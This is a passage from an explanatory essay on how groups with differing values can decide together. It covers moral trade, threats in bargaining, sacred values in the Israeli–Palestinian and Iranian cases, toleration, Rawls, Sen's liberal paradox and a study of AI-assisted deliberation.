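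A group also learns something when its members reserve judgement. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, therefore consider the principle that if nobody thinks X is at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't think so either. Like the Pareto principle, which it mirrors, this principle can give weight to spurious agreement, even when everyone's beliefs are identical.

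In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second if international events go one way, and the reverse if they go the other way. Both put the probability of the first outcome between 20% and 80%. At 80%, the reform is worth 10 to the first politician, and at 20% it is worth 10 to the second. Neither can therefore say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, though each relies on a different end of the range. Under the mirror principle, the group cannot say so either, even though the reform has a total value of −40 whichever way events go.

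Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's values are diverse enough, a group following this principle must either let one person's values decide or give weight only to people who share a single exact probability. They avoid this result by applying the principle only when people agree about the value of the outcomes. The group's range of probabilities must then include some weighted average of each combination of its members' beliefs. For example, if one member thinks 60% is plausible and another thinks 30% is, the group's range must include a probability from 30% to 60%.

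Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents a group from adopting its most optimistic estimate and discarding the lower ones. Suppose a reform is worth 30 to each of two politicians if it succeeds and −70 if it fails, so it needs a 70% chance of success to be worthwhile. One politician puts the chance at 60% to 80% and the other at 20% to 30%. Neither would endorse the reform, but a group that adopted 80% as its only probability would.

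### Several agreements instead of one

All these methods produce a single set of values for the whole group. If people's values are very different, that set may not represent anyone well. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes forming several smaller groups, each with its own agreement.

In this method, a value system consists of ratings for how well each option serves each value, and weights for how much each value matters. Each person has a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own system. The method links people whose systems are similar enough. In each round, everyone's system moves towards those of the people they are linked to, while their original views pull it back. Links form and break as the systems change, until each remaining group shares one value system.

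Suppose four friends are choosing how to travel and rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. They weight safety at 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and under the method, people who care more about a value are more resistant to changing their ratings on it. If all four reached a single agreement, they would rate the car at about 3.1, far from the first friend's 7. If the first friend stayed out, the other three would agree on about 2.5.

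Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 people who took part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the strictest limits on compromise, the participants formed 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. One of the eight groups most favoured the municipality becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider, while another liked this policy least.

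The paper also uses data on 36 countries from the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of people's attitudes. With moderate limits, the countries formed two groups. One was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and gave religion more weight. The other was mainly Western European and more permissive. The paper reports that the more religious group rated both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably, but this is so surprising that the labels may be swapped.

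In both cases, people reached agreements closer to their own values than under methods that produce a single agreement. This is partly true by definition, because the study measures success by that closeness, and a group of one matches its member perfectly. The researchers also set the limits on compromise from the distances between participants' value systems, without asking participants how much they were willing to compromise.

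Separate agreements are most useful when groups can act separately. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if each area has a clear majority from one group. Two trustees with a single grant to award cannot do this. If the limits on compromise were strict, the method would put each trustee in a group of one, and they would still have to decide which application to fund.

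## Trade and compromise between people who keep their values

Two trustees who can't agree on a grant may do better if they negotiate about more than the grant. For example, the humans-only trustee could vote for Leaflets if the other trustee promised to give part of their own income to poor communities.

Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares mainly about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Neither changes their values, and they don't need a common unit for comparing those values. Each only has to prefer the deal to no deal.

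### Two donors who cancel each other out

Moral trade is possible even between people with opposite views on an issue. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity opposing a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. If the charities are equally effective, the gifts would cancel out. Ord suggests that they instead give the money to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like.

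Suppose each of them values a dollar for their own campaign at 1, a dollar for the opposing campaign at −1 and a dollar for Oxfam at 0.4:

| | Rebecca's score | Christopher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their own campaigns | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | 800 | 800 |
| Only Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −600 | 1,400 |
| Only Christopher gives to Oxfam | 1,400 | −600 |

The deal is better for both of them than the first row, even if they value Oxfam only slightly. It can also work if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Without a deal, each would then score 1,000 − 500 = 500, so they should agree if each values a dollar for Oxfam at more than 0.25. If Christopher planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he could still give $9,000 to gun control.

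Kaczmarek and colleagues compare this to the agreement on bed nets between imaginary delegates with opposite views about creating people. In both cases, the parties need something they both value. If Rebecca and Christopher disagreed about everything, any use of the money that was better on one view would be worse on the other.

A combination of options can be better for both sides even when no single option is. Suppose two people plan to spend Sunday on separate projects, which is worth 5 to each. Working together on one person's project would be worth 12 to that person and 4 to the other, so neither wants to join the other. But tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 8 to each on average. If the opportunity comes up every week, they could take turns. They could also choose one project and have its owner donate to the other person's favourite charity.

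### Trust and the baseline

Christopher scores highest if Rebecca gives to Oxfam and he secretly gives to gun control. Ord calls confidence that the other side will do what it promised "factual trust". The two could show each other receipts and renew the deal each year, or leave a deposit with a third party. Cheating gains Christopher 600 points, so a deposit worth more than that to him would deter him if he were sure of being caught. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism he should cheat if nobody could enforce the deal and his reputation wouldn't suffer. Someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong may therefore be a better trading partner.

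Receipts don't help if Rebecca lies about what she would have done without the deal. Suppose she was going to give to Oxfam anyway. Christopher would then have scored 1,400 without the deal, but scores 800 with it. Ord calls the confidence Christopher needs "counterfactual trust" and thinks contract law can't provide it. This trust is easiest to establish between friends and for actions in the near future.

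People may also change their behaviour to get a better deal. Someone who thinks animals don't matter could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers made things worse overall. But a vegetarian might reasonably think one more offer would do some good, even if the practice of paying people encouraged others to eat meat.

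Some moral trades have taken place on a large scale. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader exchange votes. A Nader supporter in a closely contested state would vote for Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might affect the result, and Nader's national total stayed the same, which mattered because his party needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding. A US appeals court later ruled that such exchanges were legal if they were honest and no money changed hands. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

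A moral trade makes the world better according to the people who make it, but other people may think it makes the world worse, and they could be right if there is a correct moral view. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade.

### Why some views gain more than others

Forethought examines how much people with different values could gain from trade in the distant future, when they might be dividing up galaxies. The gains depend mostly on whether they want the same resources.

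Suppose there is one nearby galaxy and 99 distant ones, and two groups each start with half of every galaxy. The first group has fairly ordinary values. It assigns 95 points to a good society in the nearby galaxy and 5 points in total to good societies in all the distant ones. The second group is total utilitarian and assigns 1 point to each galaxy it can fill with happy people. Neither group values what the other would do with a galaxy. Without trade, both score 50. If the first group trades its share of the distant galaxies for the rest of the nearby one, it scores 95 and the second group scores 99.

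Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Groups might prefer different places, want different natural resources, have different attitudes to risk or differ in how long they are willing to wait.

Trade helps much less when both views are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good. Suppose both groups now give every galaxy 1 point, but one wants to fill it with blissful beings and the other with wise ones. Every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other, so exchanging galaxies can't help both. They could both gain by creating beings who are both blissful and wise. If a galaxy of such beings were worth 0.9 points to each group, both would score 90 instead of 50. If it were worth less than 0.5, they would do better to keep their resources separate. Forethought thinks a good enough combination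 is unlikely when each view's best use of resources is very specific.

People with similar views can therefore gain less from trade than people with dissimilar ones. Two people who think worship is extremely important but worship different gods want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Either of them could probably reach a better deal with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

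Deals may be easier to make before people become very rich. Many people's ordinary wants take few resources to satisfy, so they might accept a deal now that gives them most of what they want and leaves the rest to others. Once they are very rich, they may already have those things and want only more of what they value linearly, where each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. That would make them harder to satisfy. A majority could also prevent trade by banning things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

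### How threats change the outcome

In an ordinary trade, either side can refuse and be no worse off than before, but refusing a threat can leave you worse off. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Without Alice, the world would be worth 100 to Bob. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worth 40 to him, and if he gives in, it is worth 70. Either way, he is worse off than he would be without Alice.

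Alice's threat works by changing the baseline. Under the Nash solution, for example, lowering Bob's disagreement point from 100 to 40 would get her a better deal. Christopher's original plan to support gun control was not a threat to Rebecca, because he would have carried it out even if they had never spoken. Raising his planned gift to $5,000 only to make her offer more would have been a threat.

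Forethought argues that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones, so even a few carried-out threats could be disastrous. People with the right values may also be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent threats, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. Suppose Alice could threaten to make animals suffer unless Bob gives in to her demands. Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in, which removes Alice's reason to threaten him if she believes he will stick to it. If she doesn't believe him, she might make the threat and carry it out when he refuses.

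### Compromise on principle

People can accept a deal because they do better by their own values than they would without one. John Rawls called this kind of agreement a modus vivendi. People can also compromise on principle, accepting less than they could get because they think they owe it to the other side.

The difference becomes clear when one side gains power. Suppose the two trustees have agreed to fund Disease, and the all-species trustee then gets a casting vote. If this trustee agreed only for advantage, they will now fund Leaflets, which scores 20 on their view, while Disease scores 15. If they agreed on principle, they may still fund Disease, because Leaflets scores nothing on the other trustee's view and the fund belongs to both of them.

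The philosopher Simon May has argued that moral disagreement gives people no principled reason to compromise. If the other trustee's arguments show that I was wrong, changing my position is a correction, not a compromise. If they don't, I should still think Leaflets is best, and I have only practical reasons, such as keeping the peace, to accept anything else. A defender of principled compromise can reply that being right about animals doesn't entitle one trustee to make the decision alone.

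Compromise is harder to justify when one side thinks the other is defending a grave wrong. Suppose a legislator believes that abortion is equivalent to murder. Current law allows it at any stage, and the legislator can get a majority for a new law that allows it only in the first twelve weeks. Voting for the new law would prevent some abortions, but it might also make the legislator complicit in the rest, because they would have helped write the law that permits them.

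One reply is that we should judge the compromise by the difference it makes. The early abortions would have been legal anyway, and by refusing to vote for the new law, the legislator would avoid personal involvement in a wrong but fail those the law would have saved. Bernard Williams thought this kind of reasoning was incomplete. In his best-known example, a captain is about to execute twenty captives but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should accept, but that utilitarians make the choice seem too easy because they ignore that Jim himself would be the killer.

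Another reply relies on the difference between doing wrong and failing to prevent it. Ord points out that people who believe in absolute prohibitions can still make any trade that doesn't require them to break one. Rebecca and Christopher can make their trade because neither thinks it is wrong to give to Oxfam. The legislator's case is less clear, because voting for a law that permits killing is more than failing to stop it.

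The philosopher Avishai Margalit accepts many unpleasant compromises for the sake of peace, but thinks people must never agree to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Slavery is an obvious example. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) notes that Abraham Lincoln at first put national unity ahead of abolition, although he believed he had a "sacred duty" to end slavery. Later in the Civil War, he refused Confederate offers to rejoin the Union if slavery continued. Margalit's rule supports this refusal, but it would do so no matter how many more people died in the war.

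### Values that people refuse to sell

Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for any material benefit. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied such values among 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or a smaller Islamist group. All participants opposed the compromises in the study, but only some ruled them out whatever the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists" included the 46% of settlers who would never give up part of the Land of Israel and the roughly four in five refugees who would never give up the right to return to their former homes.

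Each participant read about a hypothetical peace deal with two states. A randomly chosen third read only the basic deal, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments. These are three of the six deals:

| | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
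| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for past wrongs |

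The material benefit made other participants less hostile to the deal, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Among absolutists, symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would be intensely angry or disgusted, and cut the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by about three quarters.

Ginges and colleagues explain the first result by a moral rule against measuring sacred things in material terms. A payment turns a painful concession into a sale, and a larger payment makes this more obvious. An earlier laboratory study, *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), also found that people respond with moral outrage when someone puts a price on a sacred value. The benefit doesn't have to be money. In some of the deals Ginges and colleagues tested, it was a life free of violence.

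In a symbolic concession, each side gives up something sacred in exchange for the other doing the same, so neither has to put a price on its own sacred value. Under the settlers' basic deal, Israel would already take in no refugees, so the Palestinians' concession had little practical effect. Symbolic concessions didn't make participants more confident that a deal would succeed, which suggests that people cared about the concession itself, not what it would lead to. A Hamas spokesman told the researchers in 2006 that if Israel apologized for the events of 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating" over the right of return.

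The deals were imaginary, and people might respond differently to real ones. Most of the statistical tests were also one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction, which makes one easier to find.

Three of the same researchers found a more limited effect in Iran. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online, most of them men with degrees. About 14% of those asked about nuclear energy thought Iran should not give it up for any benefit. Offering this group $40 billion or threatening sanctions lowered their approval of a deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The results combine the offer and the threat, so they are weaker evidence about either one alone.

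Dehghani and colleagues found no such effect for nuclear weapons, although 13% of respondents considered them sacred too. But the sample was only 75 people, and the difference between the energy and weapons results was not statistically significant, so the effect may not be specific to energy.

Refusals that seem absolute can also weaken over time. In a July 2022 survey, 1,160 Ukrainians rejected concessions to Russia however many people would die and however high the risk of nuclear war, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 2,580 people about two and a half years later. Ukrainians still categorically rejected Russian control, but they had become less opposed to neutrality and to giving up territory.

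Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade-off they would otherwise find outrageous when it is presented as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of the evidence for sacred values comes from situations where little is at stake, and argues that people must become more willing to compromise as the stakes rise, because no society can make unlimited sacrifices for every sacred cause.

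Sacred land may also be easier to divide than it seems. Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that people refuse to divide an abstract idea of the land, which may not match the territory on a map. Israeli governments had declared since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there. This shows that a government can give up land it has called sacred, but not that the settlers agreed. Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) found in *Contested Ground* that many Israeli Jews, including centrist voters, valued the West Bank for reasons unrelated to its material or strategic worth, which leaves leaders less room to bargain.

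Even so, there may be deals that both sides prefer to the status quo. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022 to rank possible peace deals. The deals combined changes on eight issues, including settlements, holy sites and water, which gave 256 possible combinations. On average, both groups preferred 55 of these to the status quo. The most popular included practical improvements to daily life.

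Cavatorta and colleagues collected these answers before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, and found that Israelis exposed to violence were less open to compromise. Their method also assumes that people are willing to trade one issue against another, which absolutists refuse to do. An average can also hide a minority who would violently oppose a deal. The eight issues didn't include the refugees' right of return, which most refugees in the 2007 study would not have given up for any benefit.

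## Common rules for people who do not share ends

People who refuse to trade away a sacred value may still agree to live under the same laws as people who reject that value. Toleration, voting and separation can all settle what people may do without settling whose values are right. Each requires different things of the two sides, and each fails for different reasons.

### Toleration

To tolerate a practice is to permit it while thinking it wrong, so someone who has no objection to it is indifferent rather than tolerant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a tolerant person has a reason to object to the practice, a stronger reason to accept it anyway, and a limit beyond which the objection outweighs the reason to accept it.

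The puzzle is how it can be right to permit a wrong. One answer is that the reason for thinking an act wrong and the reason for permitting it are about different things. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's example, might think it wrong to eat meat and also wrong to control other people's diets by force. The second judgement is about how people may treat one another, and it doesn't make her less sure of the first.

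Some reasons for acceptance don't hold up. Early Christian writers argued against forcing people to believe, because only sincere faith pleases God. Augustine at first agreed, but later argued that force could shake people out of their errors and lead them to believe sincerely. In 1686 the French philosopher Pierre Bayle gave a reason against force that doesn't depend on whether it works. He thought that anyone, religious or not, can recognize a duty of reciprocity, and that religious claims can't override it because they ultimately rest on personal faith.

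Toleration is also the wrong response to some objections. If a racist who refrains from discriminating counts as tolerant, then a more prejudiced racist who also refrains counts as more tolerant. The encyclopedia concludes that a racist should give up the prejudice, and that toleration is the right response only to objections free of irrational hatred.

In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, Scanlon argues that toleration requires more of people than it seems to. He isn't religious and at first thinks he loses nothing by letting others worship as they like. But people also change a society by persuasion and example, which he calls its "informal politics". He would be very unhappy if almost everyone gradually became deeply religious, even if the law still protected unbelievers. A tolerant person has to let opponents try to bring about such a change.

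Scanlon accepts this risk because the alternative is to treat fellow citizens as less than full members of society. Those citizens could include one's own children, who may grow up to want a different society. This is a good reason to tolerate a neighbour's religion, but a weaker reason to tolerate a practice that seems to have a victim. Scanlon agrees that nobody should tolerate murder, and people who think abortion is murder will say that this exception covers it. The limits of toleration therefore depend partly on the values in dispute.

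### From a truce to an overlapping consensus

When one side is much stronger, toleration is a permission that the stronger side can withdraw. The Edict of Nantes let French Protestants practise their religion in a Catholic kingdom from 1598, but Louis XIV revoked it in 1685. When the sides are about equally strong, toleration can be a truce, which requires only that each side think it benefits from keeping the peace.

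Suppose two churches each value mutual toleration at 60, winning a war and suppressing the other faith at 100, and losing at 0. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war has an expected value of 50 for both, so they keep the truce. If one church grows until its chance of winning is 70%, war has an expected value of 70 for it, so the truce ends.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) thinks a society can do better than a truce. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed values support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons. In Rawls's example, one group belongs to a religion that teaches that faith must be free, a second follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third has no complete system of values but thinks that fair cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. All three support freedom of conscience and equal political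 rights.

The test of such a consensus is whether each group would still support the rules if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both thought rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they could accept toleration only as a truce.

Rawls doubts that utilitarians pass the test, because restricting some people's liberties might increase total welfare. He hopes they can support equal rights as the best means to the greatest welfare. But that support depends on a factual belief about the effects of equal rights, and a utilitarian who came to doubt that belief could stop supporting them.

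Rawls also suggests how a truce could turn into a consensus. Most people never work out exactly how their religion or philosophy bears on the constitution. They may come to value the constitution for the cooperation it makes possible, and if they later notice a conflict, they may revise their doctrine instead of rejecting the constitution. This is a conjecture, and it works best for loosely held doctrines, because someone with a precise and complete value system has less room to adjust.

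### Public justification

An agreement on basic rights leaves open what else a legislature may do. Supporters of public justification think that laws must rest on reasons that people with different values can accept. For Rawls, these include shared political values, common sense and uncontroversial science. A legislator could defend a ban on Sunday trading by saying that workers need a common day of rest, but not by saying that God commands it.

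This approach asks people to argue for laws without appealing to what they may regard as the most important truths. Rawls concedes that its defenders can't always do this themselves. If someone says that the salvation of a whole people is worth a civil war, the defenders may have to reply that salvation doesn't require one, which is itself a religious claim.

Another difficulty is that people also disagree about justice. If disagreement about the good life prevents a government from promoting one religion, disagreement about fair taxation seems to prevent it from taxing. Jonathan Quong, a follower of Rawls, replies in 3:16 AM's *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share an ideal of fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, while disagreements about the good life may have no such common basis. But his claim about justice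 is true by definition, since he counts people as reasonable only if they share the ideal. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014) describes another response, from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who accepts that disagreement about justice can make state action illegitimate too.

Gaus's theory leaves governments with a narrow role, but it doesn't require everyone to agree on the best rule. As Cato Unbound's *The Religious Fundamentalist and Nonsectarian Liberalism* (2011) summarizes the proposal, there may be a range of institutions that each benefit everyone enough to win their assent. For example, suppose the two trustees both rate leaving the money unspent at 5. Cash scores 10 on both views, and Disease scores 15 and 9, so both trustees prefer either grant to none. Leaflets scores 20 and 0, so the humans-only trustee would rather leave the money unspent. The trustees could therefore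 rule out Leaflets and toss a coin between Cash and Disease.

But the range depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the humans-only trustee rated unspent money at −1, Leaflets would be acceptable too. The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects Gaus's approach for a different reason. He thinks that fully rational and informed people would agree, and that we may disregard unreasonable views. He would still tolerate people who hold them, because persecution has obviously bad results.

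### Majority rule, rights and the freedom to leave

Voting lets people reach a decision without agreeing on any reasons, but it requires the losers to obey. Ceva and De Bernardi (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023) argue that toleration can be a feature of the democratic process and not only of the laws it produces. A citizen who objects to an opponent's values can still treat the opponent as having equal authority over the decision.

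Simple majority rule ignores how much each side has at stake. Suppose 60 residents of a town would slightly prefer not to hear the call to prayer, which is an essential part of worship for the other 40. The majority could ban it. Constitutional rights prevent this by removing some questions from majority vote. Rawls's examples are freedom of conscience and the prohibition of slavery, which a just constitution would settle once and for all.

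Rights require the majority to give up some victories in exchange for security if it ever becomes the minority. They work less well when people disagree about what the rights are or who has them. Rawls accepts that citizens will still argue about where to draw the line between church and state and about how to distribute wealth. A right to choose one's own diet doesn't look neutral to someone who thinks animals have rights.

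People can avoid some of these disputes by living under different rules. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let rulers in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Each side had to give up control of the other's land, and Calvinists gained nothing because their religion was not one of the two choices.

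Churches and other associations can separate people without dividing territory. Scanlon thinks a church may refuse its sacraments to people who clearly reject its beliefs, since the sacraments would otherwise lose their meaning. A country should not treat citizens this way, because people become members by birth and have to obey its laws as long as they stay, and a vote keeps its meaning even if opponents also have one.

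A right to leave protects people only if they can use it. Someone who leaves a religious community may lose their home, job and family, and young children can't leave. Separation also doesn't help when one group's choices affect everyone, as with carbon emissions, or when the dispute is about victims who stay behind. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong will not be satisfied just by living in a region without it.

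### Sen's two readers

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even very limited rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude thinks nobody should read it but would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would rather make Prude read it.

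| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether to read the book themselves.

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides. The group must therefore rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
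2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides. The group must therefore rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Both people prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the group must prefer it too.

The group's ranking is now a cycle, so whichever option the group chooses, it ranks another one higher. Sen's theorem is that no rule that works for every combination of preferences can always obey the Pareto principle and also let at least two people each decide between one pair of options. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't need the independence condition.

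One reply is that Prude and Lewd can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both prefer this to letting Lewd read it, so their rights give them something to trade, as in Ord's examples. Many critics think Sen's definition of a right wrongly leaves out the power to make such contracts. But someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book, which would intrude on the private choices these rights are meant to protect.

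Sen suggested restricting the Pareto principle instead. The paradox arises only because each person has preferences about what the other reads. If we count only Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to, Lewd should get it. This is a significant concession. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) notes that economists normally assume any reasonable measure of social welfare obeys the Pareto principle.

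It also requires a way to tell which preferences are none of a person's business. That is easy when the preference is about which novels someone else reads, but hard in many serious value disagreements. The all-species trustee wants other people to stop eating meat because of what happens to animals, and would not accept that this preference is like Prude's about what Lewd reads.

### People who reject the rules

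Some people oppose equal rights or democracy itself. In his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that a society has to contain doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, just as it has to contain "war and disease", so that they don't overturn justice. Pennanen points out in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never explained what he meant by "contain".

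It could mean declining to argue with such people, or suppressing their views, either before they become dangerous or only in an emergency. Rawls seems to have favoured waiting for an emergency. He thought that restricting political speech, even speech that calls for revolution, always suspends democracy at least in part, and that only a constitutional crisis could justify doing so.

Quong would allow governments to act earlier. On his account, people are unreasonable if they reject the idea of society as fair cooperation, the freedom and equality of citizens, or the fact that reasonable people disagree about the good life. They are also unreasonable if they accept these ideas but don't give them priority. Unreasonable citizens keep the normal rights and benefits of citizenship, but nobody has to justify the rules that define those rights by reasons they would accept.

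Their rights also don't protect the pursuit of unreasonable aims. Quong argues that rights exist to uphold an ideal of free and equal citizenship, so Nazis who campaign against that ideal are not exercising a right. Parents who choose an illiberal religious school have some reasonable aims, so their claim counts, but the state may still intervene if the school would damage the children's capacity for justice. Quong sees less reason to act against reclusive groups such as the Amish, who don't try to influence the rest of society.

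Governments considering early action may find it hard to tell whether a threat is real. Pennanen also cites Cass Sunstein's warning that people become more extreme when they talk only to others who agree with them, so driving a view out of public debate could strengthen it. Martha Nussbaum argues that Rawls's definition of a reasonable doctrine is so demanding that it could exclude major religions whose members respect other people's equality.

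A deeper objection is that "reasonable" may just mean agreeing with liberals. If reasonable people are by definition those who accept liberal principles, justifying those principles to all of them is no achievement. The philosopher Paul Billingham argues that perfectionists, who think the state should promote a good way of life, could define reasonable people differently and then claim equally well to justify their laws to "all reasonable citizens".

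Quong can reply that every theory has to start from some assumptions, and that he is asking which laws are fair for people who already accept basic liberal values. That project is coherent, but it doesn't show people who reject those values why they should obey the laws. Matt Sleat compares the problem to dividing a cake. When we decide what a fair division is, we can ignore someone who wants the whole cake, but we need a further argument to justify forcing that person to accept the division.

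Liberals could answer that the rights of other people justify the force. Scanlon defends stopping persecution this way, arguing that a demand for toleration can't be a demand to do whatever one's beliefs require. Liberals who give this answer are more honest than those who claim to be neutral, because they openly rely on a judgement that persecution is wrong. Their argument also justifies less than Quong's approach, since it permits force against persecutors but not against everyone with unreasonable aims.

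Scanlon thinks that even intolerant people have a right to speak and take part in politics. They have this right because they are citizens, not because their opinions deserve a hearing, so someone can dismiss their values and still accept their right to vote.

### Whether talking helps

Discussion might make common rules easier to agree on. In research on citizens' assemblies, where randomly selected people discuss public issues, opinions have sometimes converged and sometimes polarized.

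A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures changes in people's views. Organizers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together for moderated discussions and sessions with experts who answer their questions, and then survey them again. Participants get new information as well as a discussion, so a difference between the two surveys could come from either or both.

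In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a cheaper method with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Groups of about five answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. An AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and picked the likely winners. The members ranked these statements and criticized the most popular one, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote.

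In 75 of the groups, an additional participant acted as a mediator, who also wrote statements and could earn a bonus if the others preferred them. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI was better than an expert mediator.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching sides usually moves this measure by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one person switching sides in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39% in the first of three samples. In a separate sample of 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change.

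Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but not because the system ignored dissent. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total, and their weight was about 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues also found signs of similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than anything particular to AI.

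They repeated the procedure with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The final survey came immediately after the discussions, so these results don't show how long the changes lasted.

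The system used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far less capable than current ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well AI could mediate today. The system also couldn't check facts, and the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* observes that people have speculated a lot about such tools but done relatively little to test whether they work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people have little chance to form such relationships through private exchanges with a machine.

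People can also change their opinion about a policy without changing their terminal values. Someone might come to favour a smaller prison population after hearing that prison does little to reduce crime, while caring about safety and punishment as much as before. Likewise, people can endorse a group statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Either kind of agreement may be enough for a group that only needs a decision. To find out whether discussion changes what people want for its own sake, researchers would have to ask them before and after the discussion what they would choose if the facts were fixed.
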